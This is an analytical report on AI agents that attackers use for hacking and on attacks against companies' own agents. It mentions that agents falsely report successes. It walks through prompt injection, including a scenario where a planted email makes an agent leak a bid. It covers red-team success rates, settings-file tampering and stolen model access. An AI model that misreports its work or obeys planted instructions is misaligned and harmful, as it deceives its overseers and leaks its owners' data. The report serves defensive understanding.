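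The figure of more than 100 breaches is based mainly on the records in Cairn. Agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign, so some of these breaches may not have happened. The breaches that companies described were less serious than break-ins to their internal networks.

Still, the agents did more than run a scanner. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and a subtle flaw in how it handled data, and, after hours of trial and error, reported running commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, had assumed that such agents would need some supervision, but the campaign changed his mind. The attacker chose the kind of target and the preferred methods but apparently left the intrusions themselves to the agents,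 so the operation was unattended, unlike Vapor Panda's.

### From a patch to an attack without a person

Attackers have long studied patches by hand to find flaws they can exploit on unpatched systems. In November 2026, Google reported finding a server on which an attacker had automated the whole process with a framework called exploit_agent. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the system compares versions of popular web applications, finds the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google said it had seen attackers find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time."

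Weeks earlier, when CrowdStrike published its Vapor Panda findings, Google's Rohit Nambiar had said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Google has now seen a system go from a patch to an attack on its own, but that is only part of an intrusion. A complete intrusion also includes choosing a victim, spreading through the network and using what the attacker finds there. The server held scripts for some of the later stages, such as exploring an internal network and keeping access to it, but the press accounts don't establish that exploit_agent decided when to run them.

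The same server held data stolen from victims, so its operator had carried out real attacks. The data suggests the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator also had tools for guessing passwords, so the data doesn't show how many of the thefts began with a flaw that exploit_agent had found. A note in Russian said one AI access key was for an exploit_agent "pilot", which suggests the system was still on trial. Google's findings therefore don't support headlines about the first autonomous AI cyberattack.

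Automated exploit writing also produces many exploits that don't work. Hundreds of these appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws on 21 October. Google says security specialists had to check each one. This is less of a problem for an attacker with a system like exploit_agent, who can run an exploit against a target and see at once whether it works.

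### Stolen access to models

Agent frameworks use a lot of tokens, and many attackers get them with stolen API keys or by breaking into a victim's cloud account, a practice security specialists call LLMjacking. Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, $1 million in total.

Thieves used to want this access mainly for other purposes. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to see what would happen. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that whoever took it ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly for a sexual role-play chatbot. By January 2026, an organised resale trade existed. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent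 below the normal price.

Google's November report lists underground prices from 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. Even the lowest is about eight times what AISI paid per token for DeepSeek V4-Pro in its tests. Buyers therefore probably want something other than the cheapest tokens, perhaps a stronger model, one whose safeguards the seller has already removed, or an account that doesn't lead back to them.

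Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal this access. The company runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy servers that attract attackers so that researchers can study them. According to a summary by Amazon's Moses, between 3 October and 5 November ARTEX agents sent requests containing their operating memory to decoys posing as services that provide access to AI models. An agent that tries to use a decoy as its model sends it the whole history of its work, which is probably how Amazon obtained these records.

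The largest campaign in those records funded itself with stolen API keys. Agents searched for exposed AI applications, took the keys stored in them, tested each one and added those that worked to a shared pool, which they used to run more searches. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators had the agents go through countries in a fixed order, favour companies over personal projects and grade each key by what it gave access to. Gateways that connect a company's software to several AI providers were valuable targets because one break-in could yield keys for all of those providers.

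The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the agents didn't necessarily breach them all. The company has moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were behind the campaigns. If an attacker like the one using Cairn paid with stolen keys, the keys' owners would bear the $50 cost per breach. The attacker could then continue until the owners cancelled the keys, and would care much less about wasted attempts.

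Amazon's decoys have also caught what was probably an unattended agent during an intrusion. One decoy posed as a server that gives AI agents access to tools, one of which handed out fake cloud credentials. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that the agent tested the credentials in under 10 seconds, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It requested a key to Amazon's AI model service and tried five ways of removing data, changing its method after each failure, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Amazon has moderate confidence that no person was steering it. The decoy made the first step very easy by offering credentials to any visitor, but real companies also leave credentials where strangers can find them.

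## Counts across many attackers and attacks

The published figures suggest that agent-run attacks became much more common during 2026, especially in the autumn, but they don't give a reliable share of all attacks. Measuring how many criminals and spies use agents, and whether that number is growing, requires counting attackers or attacks and distinguishing an agent's work from a person's.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

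*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts in that period too, but the study includes only those with enough detail to show which techniques the attacker used.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which then had 14 tactics. This gave 13,873 observations. The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

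| What attackers used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their tools, and only 54 of the 832 used it to spread through a network (lateral movement). That 6.5 per cent is the closest the study comes to measuring agent-run intrusion, but it may include people who asked Claude for advice and typed the commands themselves. About 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, but some may have had it write malware rather than run the attack. The researchers couldn't directly count agents that link several stages together or decide by themselves where to go next, because the catalogue had no entry for that behaviour.

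The study also covers only Claude. An attacker who ran an open-weight model, or whom Anthropic never caught, isn't in it.

### How the risk score works

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (0–35):** how clearly the attacker meant harm, how skilled they were and how they tried to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (0–35):** how far the model could help with the harm, and through which interface. Programming interfaces and coding agents get the most points because they can automate actions.
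- **Impact (0–30):** the actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice somebody who has built working malware but hasn't used it yet. With 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, that person scores 60 by addition but zero by multiplication. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

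Claude grades each attacker's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. To test how much this grade matters, the researchers removed it from the score. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). The test is less informative about changes over time, because accounts near the boundary between low and medium risk can cross it without moving far in the ranking.

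Attackers who used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all attackers. Some of that gap probably comes from how the score is calculated, since attackers already inside a victim's network tend to get more points for impact.

### Riskier attackers or better detection

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving from preparation to live operations without having to become more skilled themselves. They also report that account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. It is unclear whether these last four figures are relative changes or percentage points.

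These shifts in technique are small compared with the jump in scores, and the researchers call them subtle. The balance between early and late stages of attack also stayed about the same all year. One possible explanation is that many accounts score close to the boundary for medium risk, so a slight increase moves many of them across it.

Better detection could also produce the whole rise without any change among the attackers. Suppose that 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 10 per cent of each group. It bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33 per cent of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it has become better at spotting dangerous behaviour and catches 25 per cent of the higher-risk group, but still only 10 per cent of the low-risk group. It bans 200 low-risk and 250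 higher-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share rises to 56 per cent.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its detection improved that much, but Guru and colleagues accept that improvements may have contributed. The way they selected accounts could have had a similar effect, because someone who runs a live operation through a coding agent leaves a longer record than someone who asks a few questions. Faster bans, however, would lower the scores by stopping some attackers before they reached a live operation.

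The upward trend is believable, since the campaigns that Anthropic and others described in 2026 also involved more live work by agents, but the size of the rise is much less certain. A repeat of the study would probably find more high-risk accounts even if attackers' behavior had not changed, because Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques that go with high scores.

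### CrowdStrike's count of agent-run attacks

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers, so the company can watch intruders directly, whichever model they use. In its report on 2025, the company found criminals using agents, but not yet at scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions*. By early September 2026, it had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). The company then observed roughly 45 agent-run attacks in September and 126 in October, with a day or two of the month left, according to The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop.

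These are the most direct counts available, but the press accounts include no rule for deciding that an agent was responsible. In the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike had transcripts of the agents' work, which are very strong evidence. In other cases, analysts probably have to judge by behaviour. Meyers cited Vault Panda, a Chinese-linked group whose agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about 19 a minute. Speed alone doesn't show that an agent was responsible, since an ordinary script can be faster. A better sign is that the intruder responds sensibly to an unexpected error within seconds. Meyers said his team watched Vault Panda's agent "learn in real time."

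It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. It estimated that Vapor Panda alone had compromised about 140 organisations in October, more than the company's total of 126 for all attackers that month. The monthly count must therefore use a different unit or a stricter standard of proof.

Part of the increase from September to October may be attacks that analysts would earlier have attributed to a fast human or a script, because security firms learned during those weeks to recognize ARTEX in logs. But ARTEX was also free and spreading at the time, which would increase the true number of attacks. In either case, a near-tripling over one month is too little data to project forward.

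CrowdStrike's 2026 threat hunting report shows a rise of roughly 4 per cent in intrusions of all kinds, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. The new count includes automated attacks that earlier editions left out, so the rise would have been smaller on the old definition. This is some evidence against the view that cheap agents had already caused a large increase in break-ins. But the report came out in early August, before most of the known ARTEX attacks, and agents may also have done work that people would otherwise have done, which wouldn't add to the total.

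CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 per cent in 2025. The figure covers attackers who use AI, perhaps only to write emails, so it doesn't show that agents ran the attacks.

The other figure is a ratio of 2.5 between alerts set off by AI agents and alerts set off by humans. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) presents this as a comparison of rates, but a CrowdStrike press release (2026) presents it as a comparison of growth. Either way, the figure concerns risky behaviour on company computers, as Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) explains. Much of that behaviour probably comes from agents that the companies' own staff use.

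### Breaches and exploited flaws

Wider breach statistics count every breach, so they don't depend on recognising agents, but they also can't show how many breaches involved one. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the company's annual breach report. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of breaches, and for the first time in the report's 19 years this was more common than using stolen credentials.

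Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* has a misleading headline, because the 31 per cent covers all exploited flaws, whether or not AI was involved. The same article quotes Verizon's more modest conclusion that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect." The breach data come from 2025, so they predate the strongest models. Verizon's report also isn't independent of the study of banned accounts, since Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the same data.

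More recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which compares software flaws that became public with flaws that attackers used. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The averages for high-risk flaws are calculated from totals of 28 and 75.

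| Average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Zero-days account for about 3 of the 7.5 extra flaws a month, so most of the growth came from n-days. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and write exploits faster.

August 2026 had 22 exploited zero-days. Without it, the monthly average for 2026 would be about 9.4, only slightly above 2025. Google urges caution about monthly figures because one attacker may use several zero-days in a single campaign and one software maker may announce several at once, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). This clustering makes a month like August more likely than it would be if zero-days turned up independently. At a steady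 eight a month, independent zero-days would reach 22 or more in only about one month in 30,000.

The total for 2026 so far is harder to dismiss. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and found that the yearly count had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. At an average of 11 a month, the first eight months of 2026 had about 88, nearly as many as all of 2025.

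Even a real increase in attacks may have causes other than attackers' use of AI. The number of flaws made public each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, giving attackers more to choose from. They exploited only about 1 in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but at that rate, more disclosures would still lead to more attacks.

Some of those flaws became public because defenders used AI to look for them. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups did so within a week. AI therefore added to the count of exploited flaws even if none of the attackers used AI.

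These totals can also miss attacks that involved AI. The zero-day exploit that criminals probably made with AI may not be counted, because Google may have stopped the attack before it began. To isolate the effect of AI, investigators would have to record whether an agent took part in each breach, or compare similar attackers who do and don't use one.

### Decoys and fraud

Decoy servers could in principle be used to measure the share of hostile traffic that comes from agents, because honest users have no reason to connect to a decoy and its owner can record every visitor. The owner would also need to recognise the agents. Amazon recognised ARTEX agents on its decoys in October and November because the agents sent the decoys records of their own work. An agent that didn't do this could pass for an ordinary script, so a count made this way is a minimum. It would also cover only part of the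 threat, since decoys mainly attract attackers who search the internet for easy openings, and a spy who targets a particular ministry is unlikely to connect to a decoy.

Fraud losses are even harder to connect to AI. Victims know how much money they lost, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The scammer may also have used AI for something the victim never saw, such as choosing whom to contact. Any total for AI-assisted fraud therefore depends heavily on guesses by victims and investigators.

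Counts of attempts show that phishing is growing. CrowdStrike reports that intrusions involving voice phishing doubled in the first half of 2026. Monthly attempts at device code phishing rose 15-fold. This technique tricks people into approving an attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page. Verizon found that social engineering on mobile phones succeeded 40 per cent more often.

This is consistent with the fall in phishing among Anthropic's banned accounts. The experiment in Braunschweig showed that writing a convincing email doesn't require one of the best models, so criminals may have moved that work to cheaper models whose use Anthropic can't see. The fall could also reflect which accounts Anthropic caught. The growth in phishing doesn't show that AI caused it, because criminals also copy successful tricks from each other.

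### Forecasts and how they have fared

Several organisations have published forecasts about agent-run attacks, and most of those that can already be checked were too cautious. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to complete its Zero Energy range, but two did. Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had predicted that attackers would need about a year to start using the most advanced models. According to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*, Unit 42's Sam Rubin said in late August 2026 that the time had already come. He gave the example of an intruder who used an agent framework to exploit 50 flaws and attack paths in one organisation within 10 hours, which he thought would take humans a couple of weeks.

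AISI underestimated what models could do in a practice network without defenders, while Unit 42 expected criminals to start using them later than they did. A single case from a company that sells security services is fairly weak evidence that the whole prediction has come true, though CrowdStrike's counts for the following two months also support that conclusion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February that nobody had reported an attack run entirely by AI. Later events have made that partly out of date. In both the exploit_agent and Cairn cases, a human still seems to have decided what kind of target to go after, so whether the statement still holds depends on whether that decision counts as part of the attack.

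It is too early to check other forecasts. AISI can check Peter Haigh's forecast about open-weight models in 2027 by running them on Zero Energy. Google expects the growth in disclosed and exploited flaws to continue in the short to medium term.

According to Mynavi News, CrowdStrike forecast in October 2026 that intrusions using agents will almost certainly increase in number and sophistication, and that within 12 months, attackers with little skill may be running campaigns on the scale of organised criminals or state-linked groups. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, puts the second prediction more strongly, writing that low-skilled hackers are "likely" to become much more dangerous.

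CrowdStrike's prediction of more intrusions was safe, because its own count was already rising when it made the forecast. Its prediction about unskilled attackers is bolder and harder to check. Frameworks already let one person attack hundreds of organisations, so the number of targets alone will not show whether the prediction came true. A fair test would identify attackers with little skill and compare how many well-defended organisations they get into before and after October 2027. The result would be more convincing if someone other than CrowdStrike did the counting.

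## How agents with system access are themselves attacked

In the attacks counted so far, the agents belonged to the attackers. Many companies now run their own agents with access to mailboxes, browsers and command lines, and an attacker who takes control of one can do whatever its owner allows it to do. Attackers can take control by planting text that the model treats as instructions (prompt injection), or by tampering with the agent's files, settings or keys, as they could with any other program. Researchers have measured prompt injection in detail, but most publicly documented criminal cases involve tampering.

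### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

The scaffold sends the whole prompt back to the model at every step, so the owner's goal, the standing instructions and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text. Scaffolds label the parts, but the labels are just more text. Developers also train models to give the owner's instructions more weight, which usually works but, unlike a lock on a file, is not guaranteed to. Xu and colleagues call it "instruction boundary collapse" when an agent no longer separates directives from content.

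A filter can't just remove every instruction from what an agent reads, because the agent's job often requires following written instructions. An owner who asks an agent to install a program, for example, expects it to follow the steps in the manual. The agent has to judge which instructions its owner would want it to follow, and an attacker tries to make it choose wrongly.

Websites once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the NCSC warns that language models do not separate commands from data internally, so developers may never eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

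The user is the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. Xu and colleagues trace both mainly to the same failure to keep instructions and content apart. They also point out that an agent's long memory and many steps can turn a small compromise into a failure of the whole job. For example, planted text that gets into the summary replacing an agent's older history can keep influencing the agent after the original page has dropped out of the prompt.

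The agent acts with its owner's permissions even when it follows a stranger's instructions. Its requests to a mail server, for example, carry a valid login, so the server cannot distinguish them from requests the owner wanted.

### From a received email to a leaked document

Suppose a small architecture firm gives its office manager an agent that can read her mail, search the firm's shared files and send replies. Each morning she asks it to summarise the new messages and deal with routine requests. One message, from somebody posing as a flooring supplier, is mostly a price list, but it includes a passage meant for the agent that asks for the firm's draft bid on a school extension.

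The scaffold fetches the message and adds it to the prompt, below the manager's request. The model mistakes the passage for one of the routine requests and calls for a file search. The scaffold runs the search because the manager is allowed to see those files. The model then calls for a reply with the draft attached, and the scaffold sends it. In its summary to the manager, the agent accurately reports that it answered a supplier's question.

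The attacker didn't need a password, an exploit or malware, and the manager didn't click on anything. The message appears in the mail log as an ordinary one from her account. The attempt could have failed if the model had recognised the passage as suspicious, as models usually do in recent tests of a single attempt, or if the scaffold had asked the manager before sending a file to a new address.

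If the agent also had a shell, the same email could have started an intrusion. The agent might have run a command for the attacker or handed over a stored credential, and the attacker could have used either to reach other machines.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The agent in the example had three permissions that are dangerous together. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, described them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, because he uses the untrusted content to get his text to the model, the private data is what he steals, and the external communication sends it out.

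A mailbox alone provides all three, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send messages. A browser comes close. If the owner is signed in to websites, the agent can read private pages. Even an agent that only reads the web can send data out, because the address it opens can carry information to whoever runs the site. The table shows how the test applies to some invented agents.

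| What the agent does | Private data | Untrusted content | Channel outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and answers the owner's mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises mail but can't send anything or open links | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researches public websites with no logins or files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emails reports based only on figures that staff enter | Yes | No | Yes |

Even the last three agents aren't entirely safe. The second could give its owner a false summary, and the fourth becomes vulnerable as soon as an employee pastes in a paragraph from a customer. Owners can also create the dangerous combination by accident, because they often add tools one at a time and each looks harmless on its own.

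Meta turned the idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without human supervision. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers damage such as deleted files.

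Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, if an agent reads strangers' comments and can edit a public website, a planted comment could make it deface the site even if it has no access to private data. The rule also requires human supervision for many of the jobs people most want to hand over, since a useful assistant has to read incoming mail, know its owner's affairs and reply.

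### Success rates in tests and competitions

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) gives an early measurement of how often attacks on a browser agent succeed. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a security measure got the agent to delete its user's messages without asking. New safeguards lowered the overall rate to 11.2 per cent.

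*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early test, a public competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They tried to get the agents to break their rules by, for example, disclosing data or making illicit payments. Only about 3 per cent of the 1.8 million attacks worked (more than 60,000), but nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. Participants could type to some of the agents directly as well as plant text for them to read, so the 3 per cent figure includes both kinds of attack.

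Developers now report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results from a benchmark made up of strong attacks and run by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. The last column of the table applies the retry formula, 1−(1−q)^k.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
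|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured attack success rate is close to the formula's prediction at ten attempts but far below it at a hundred, so the attempts can't have been independent. The same kinds of attack probably succeed quickly in some situations and fail repeatedly in others. The model was therefore more robust than the formula predicts from its single-attempt rate, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in most cases.

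How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the agent's setting. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker allowed 200 attempts never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

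### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who wants one particular firm's documents can email its agent repeatedly. Each email costs almost nothing, and a failed attempt often leaves only an odd message in a crowded inbox. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1−0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A low success rate per attempt is therefore weak evidence that the firm is safe.

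The single-attempt rate matters more to an attacker who doesn't care which firm he gets into. If he sends one message to 10,000 agents and it works 1 per cent of the time, he can expect to hijack about 100 of them. But many of those agents will run on the same few models, so a given message may work on thousands of them or fail on all of them.

Repeated attempts to attack an agent can also alert its owner, as they do in a network intrusion. But an attacker can often test attacks in private on his own copy of the agent, then send only the one that worked. A developer can watch for such testing on its own service, but not when the attacker uses an open-weight model and an open-source scaffold.

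### Why adaptive attackers beat fixed tests

A fixed test uses attacks written before the defence existed. AgentDojo, a widely used 2024 benchmark, has 629 such cases, set in office work, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. These tests are useful for comparing models, but a defence can pass them by blocking familiar attacks while remaining weak against new ones. In Anthropic's browser pilot, new safeguards cut the success rate of four types of browser attack from 35.7 per cent to zero, but the rate on the broader set of tests was still 11.2 per cent.

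A real attacker sees how the agent responds and changes the text accordingly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The original reports on most of these defences gave near-zero success rates for attackers. Attacks that the researchers tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Human attackers also beat the defences in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

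The researchers had more time, computing power and knowledge of each defence than a typical criminal has, so their results are best read as the success rate a determined specialist could reach. They don't show how often an ordinary campaign succeeds, but they do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a defence is secure.

These tests also leave out some of what a real theft requires. Testers usually count an attack as successful when the agent takes the forbidden action in a simulated mailbox or website. A thief has to guess which tools the agent has, get the agent to read his text at the right moment and gain something valuable.

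### Prompt injection in real products

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that a theft like the one at the invented architecture firm was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers questions using a company's own mail and files. In their attack, called EchoLeak, one email was enough to make Copilot disclose internal data when the recipient later asked it about a related subject. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

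There is much less public evidence of criminal use. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic lists "prompt injection of LiteLLM or OpenClaw deployments" among the methods opportunistic attackers use, along with hunting for leaked keys and racing to exploit newly patched flaws. Both are attractive targets. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to many AI providers and commonly holds the keys for all of them, while OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, may have access to its owner's mailbox, files and shell. But Anthropic mentions these attacks only as a general class and names no victims, so the report doesn't show how often they work.

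The thefts of keys from AI gateways that Amazon recorded in the autumn don't fill the gap, because the attackers broke into exposed applications and there is no sign that they had to persuade a model of anything. AISI's runaway Mythos 5 agent doesn't fill it either, because it targeted people's AI coding tools but did no known harm.

Criminals may rarely use prompt injection because stolen passwords and unpatched software are easier and more predictable to exploit. Victims may also fail to notice prompt injection, since their logs show their own agent taking actions it is allowed to take. The public cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

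### Tampering with coding assistants

A suspected North Korean group that Google tracks as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE took control of what happened when developers started their coding agent, without having to fool the model. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the group's attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The attackers posed as recruiters, using AI-generated profile photos that were identified by a hidden watermark. They sent their targets to fake meeting platforms, which got them to run supposed diagnostic scripts, a trick known as ClickFix in which victims start the malware themselves.

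Once inside, the group moved into the companies' internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code so that launching it also downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. As they spread, the attackers created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft's Copilot, so that an administrator would probably take them for part of an approved AI tool.

The program around the model followed its altered settings, as ordinary software does, and nothing in this account suggests that Claude read and obeyed a planted message. An attacker gains a lot from changing these settings because developers start their coding agents often and tend to have valuable credentials on their machines. Colleagues who download the same repository may get the altered settings too. Press accounts of Google's report don't include the number of victims or what the group stole through the backdoor.

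In September, Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, reported on flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and three other coding agents that let a malicious code repository run commands on a developer's computer without asking for approval. The flaws were in how the agents processed hidden settings for Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, not in the models. In February, Ankura (2026) had described flaws in Claude Code, found by the security company Check Point, that could let an untrusted repository run commands and steal the developer's Anthropic API keys. Both reports describe flaws disclosed by researchers, and neither shows that criminals had used them.

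A more resistant model would do little to stop attacks through settings files, because the harmful command comes from the settings and the model has no chance to refuse it. A company that checks every settings file can still lose a document through an email containing planted instructions. Investigators need to know which attack occurred before they can say what would have prevented it.

### Malicious packages and the developer's own AI

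Developers build most software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into packages for Nx, a tool for building software. The security company StepSecurity reported that the code looked for AI command-line tools already on the developer's computer, including Claude and Gemini, and prompted them to search for files worth stealing.

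In the Nx case, a model followed an attacker's instructions, but they came from malware already running with the developer's permissions. The malware used the agent as a search tool, much as it might have used any other program on the machine. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker gains access by planting text for the agent to read.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a series of attacks by UNC6780, a group that Google believes is after money. The group compromised packages on several major public software registries, including PyPI and npm. Its malware, Dustmaker, steals credentials and can take access tokens from the automated systems that build and publish software. The group then uses these tokens to release infected versions that pass automated trust checks. Dustmaker also plants or changes files in the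 hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use, where they blend in with the many files these tools create.

UNC6780 also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, which supplies the resale trade in stolen model access. Google thinks the speed of AI-assisted programming has probably led developers to look less closely at the packages they install. It also expects imitators, because the group's malware is now open source.

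Some attackers treat AI assistants as an obstacle. Mirage Kitten, an espionage group linked to Iran, sends developers fake job offers with a "coding test" that contains malware. According to Ankura, the group sometimes forbids the use of AI assistants in the test, probably because an assistant might notice the malicious code. The fake recruitment needs no AI. UNK_DeadDrop, a likely North Korean group, used fake coding tasks to steal cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*).

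### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in by far the largest known cryptocurrency theft. Binance says they used an internal AI tool during the attack. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, and The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, which carries the New York Times' account, both report this, but they rely on Binance's own initial report and so don't independently confirm the company's claim.

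The attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets searched for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026).

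In September, somebody posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a job-hunting site. After two rounds of interviews, one with the supposed head of an invented company, the engineer downloaded an assessment task onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.

On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines, one of which belonged to the man they had targeted in June. His computer held a token with permission to deploy software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials and this access to reach the service that approves transactions from Binance's wallets. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and kept stealing for nearly four hours. Binance and its partners froze close to $3 billion of the stolen funds.

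The AI tool helped the attackers with lateral movement, the stage of an intrusion at which test agents often got stuck. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods but doesn't explain how they compromised it. They may have planted text that made an agent act for them. They may have used the engineer's login to give the tool instructions, or altered its files or settings so that it delivered malware to his colleagues. Only the first would be prompt injection, and no published detail makes it more likely than the others.

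Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), but a company would probably do that in any of the three cases. The article also says that the attackers used the tool to gain control of the two engineers' wallets, while Reuters and The New York Times refer to the engineers' computers.

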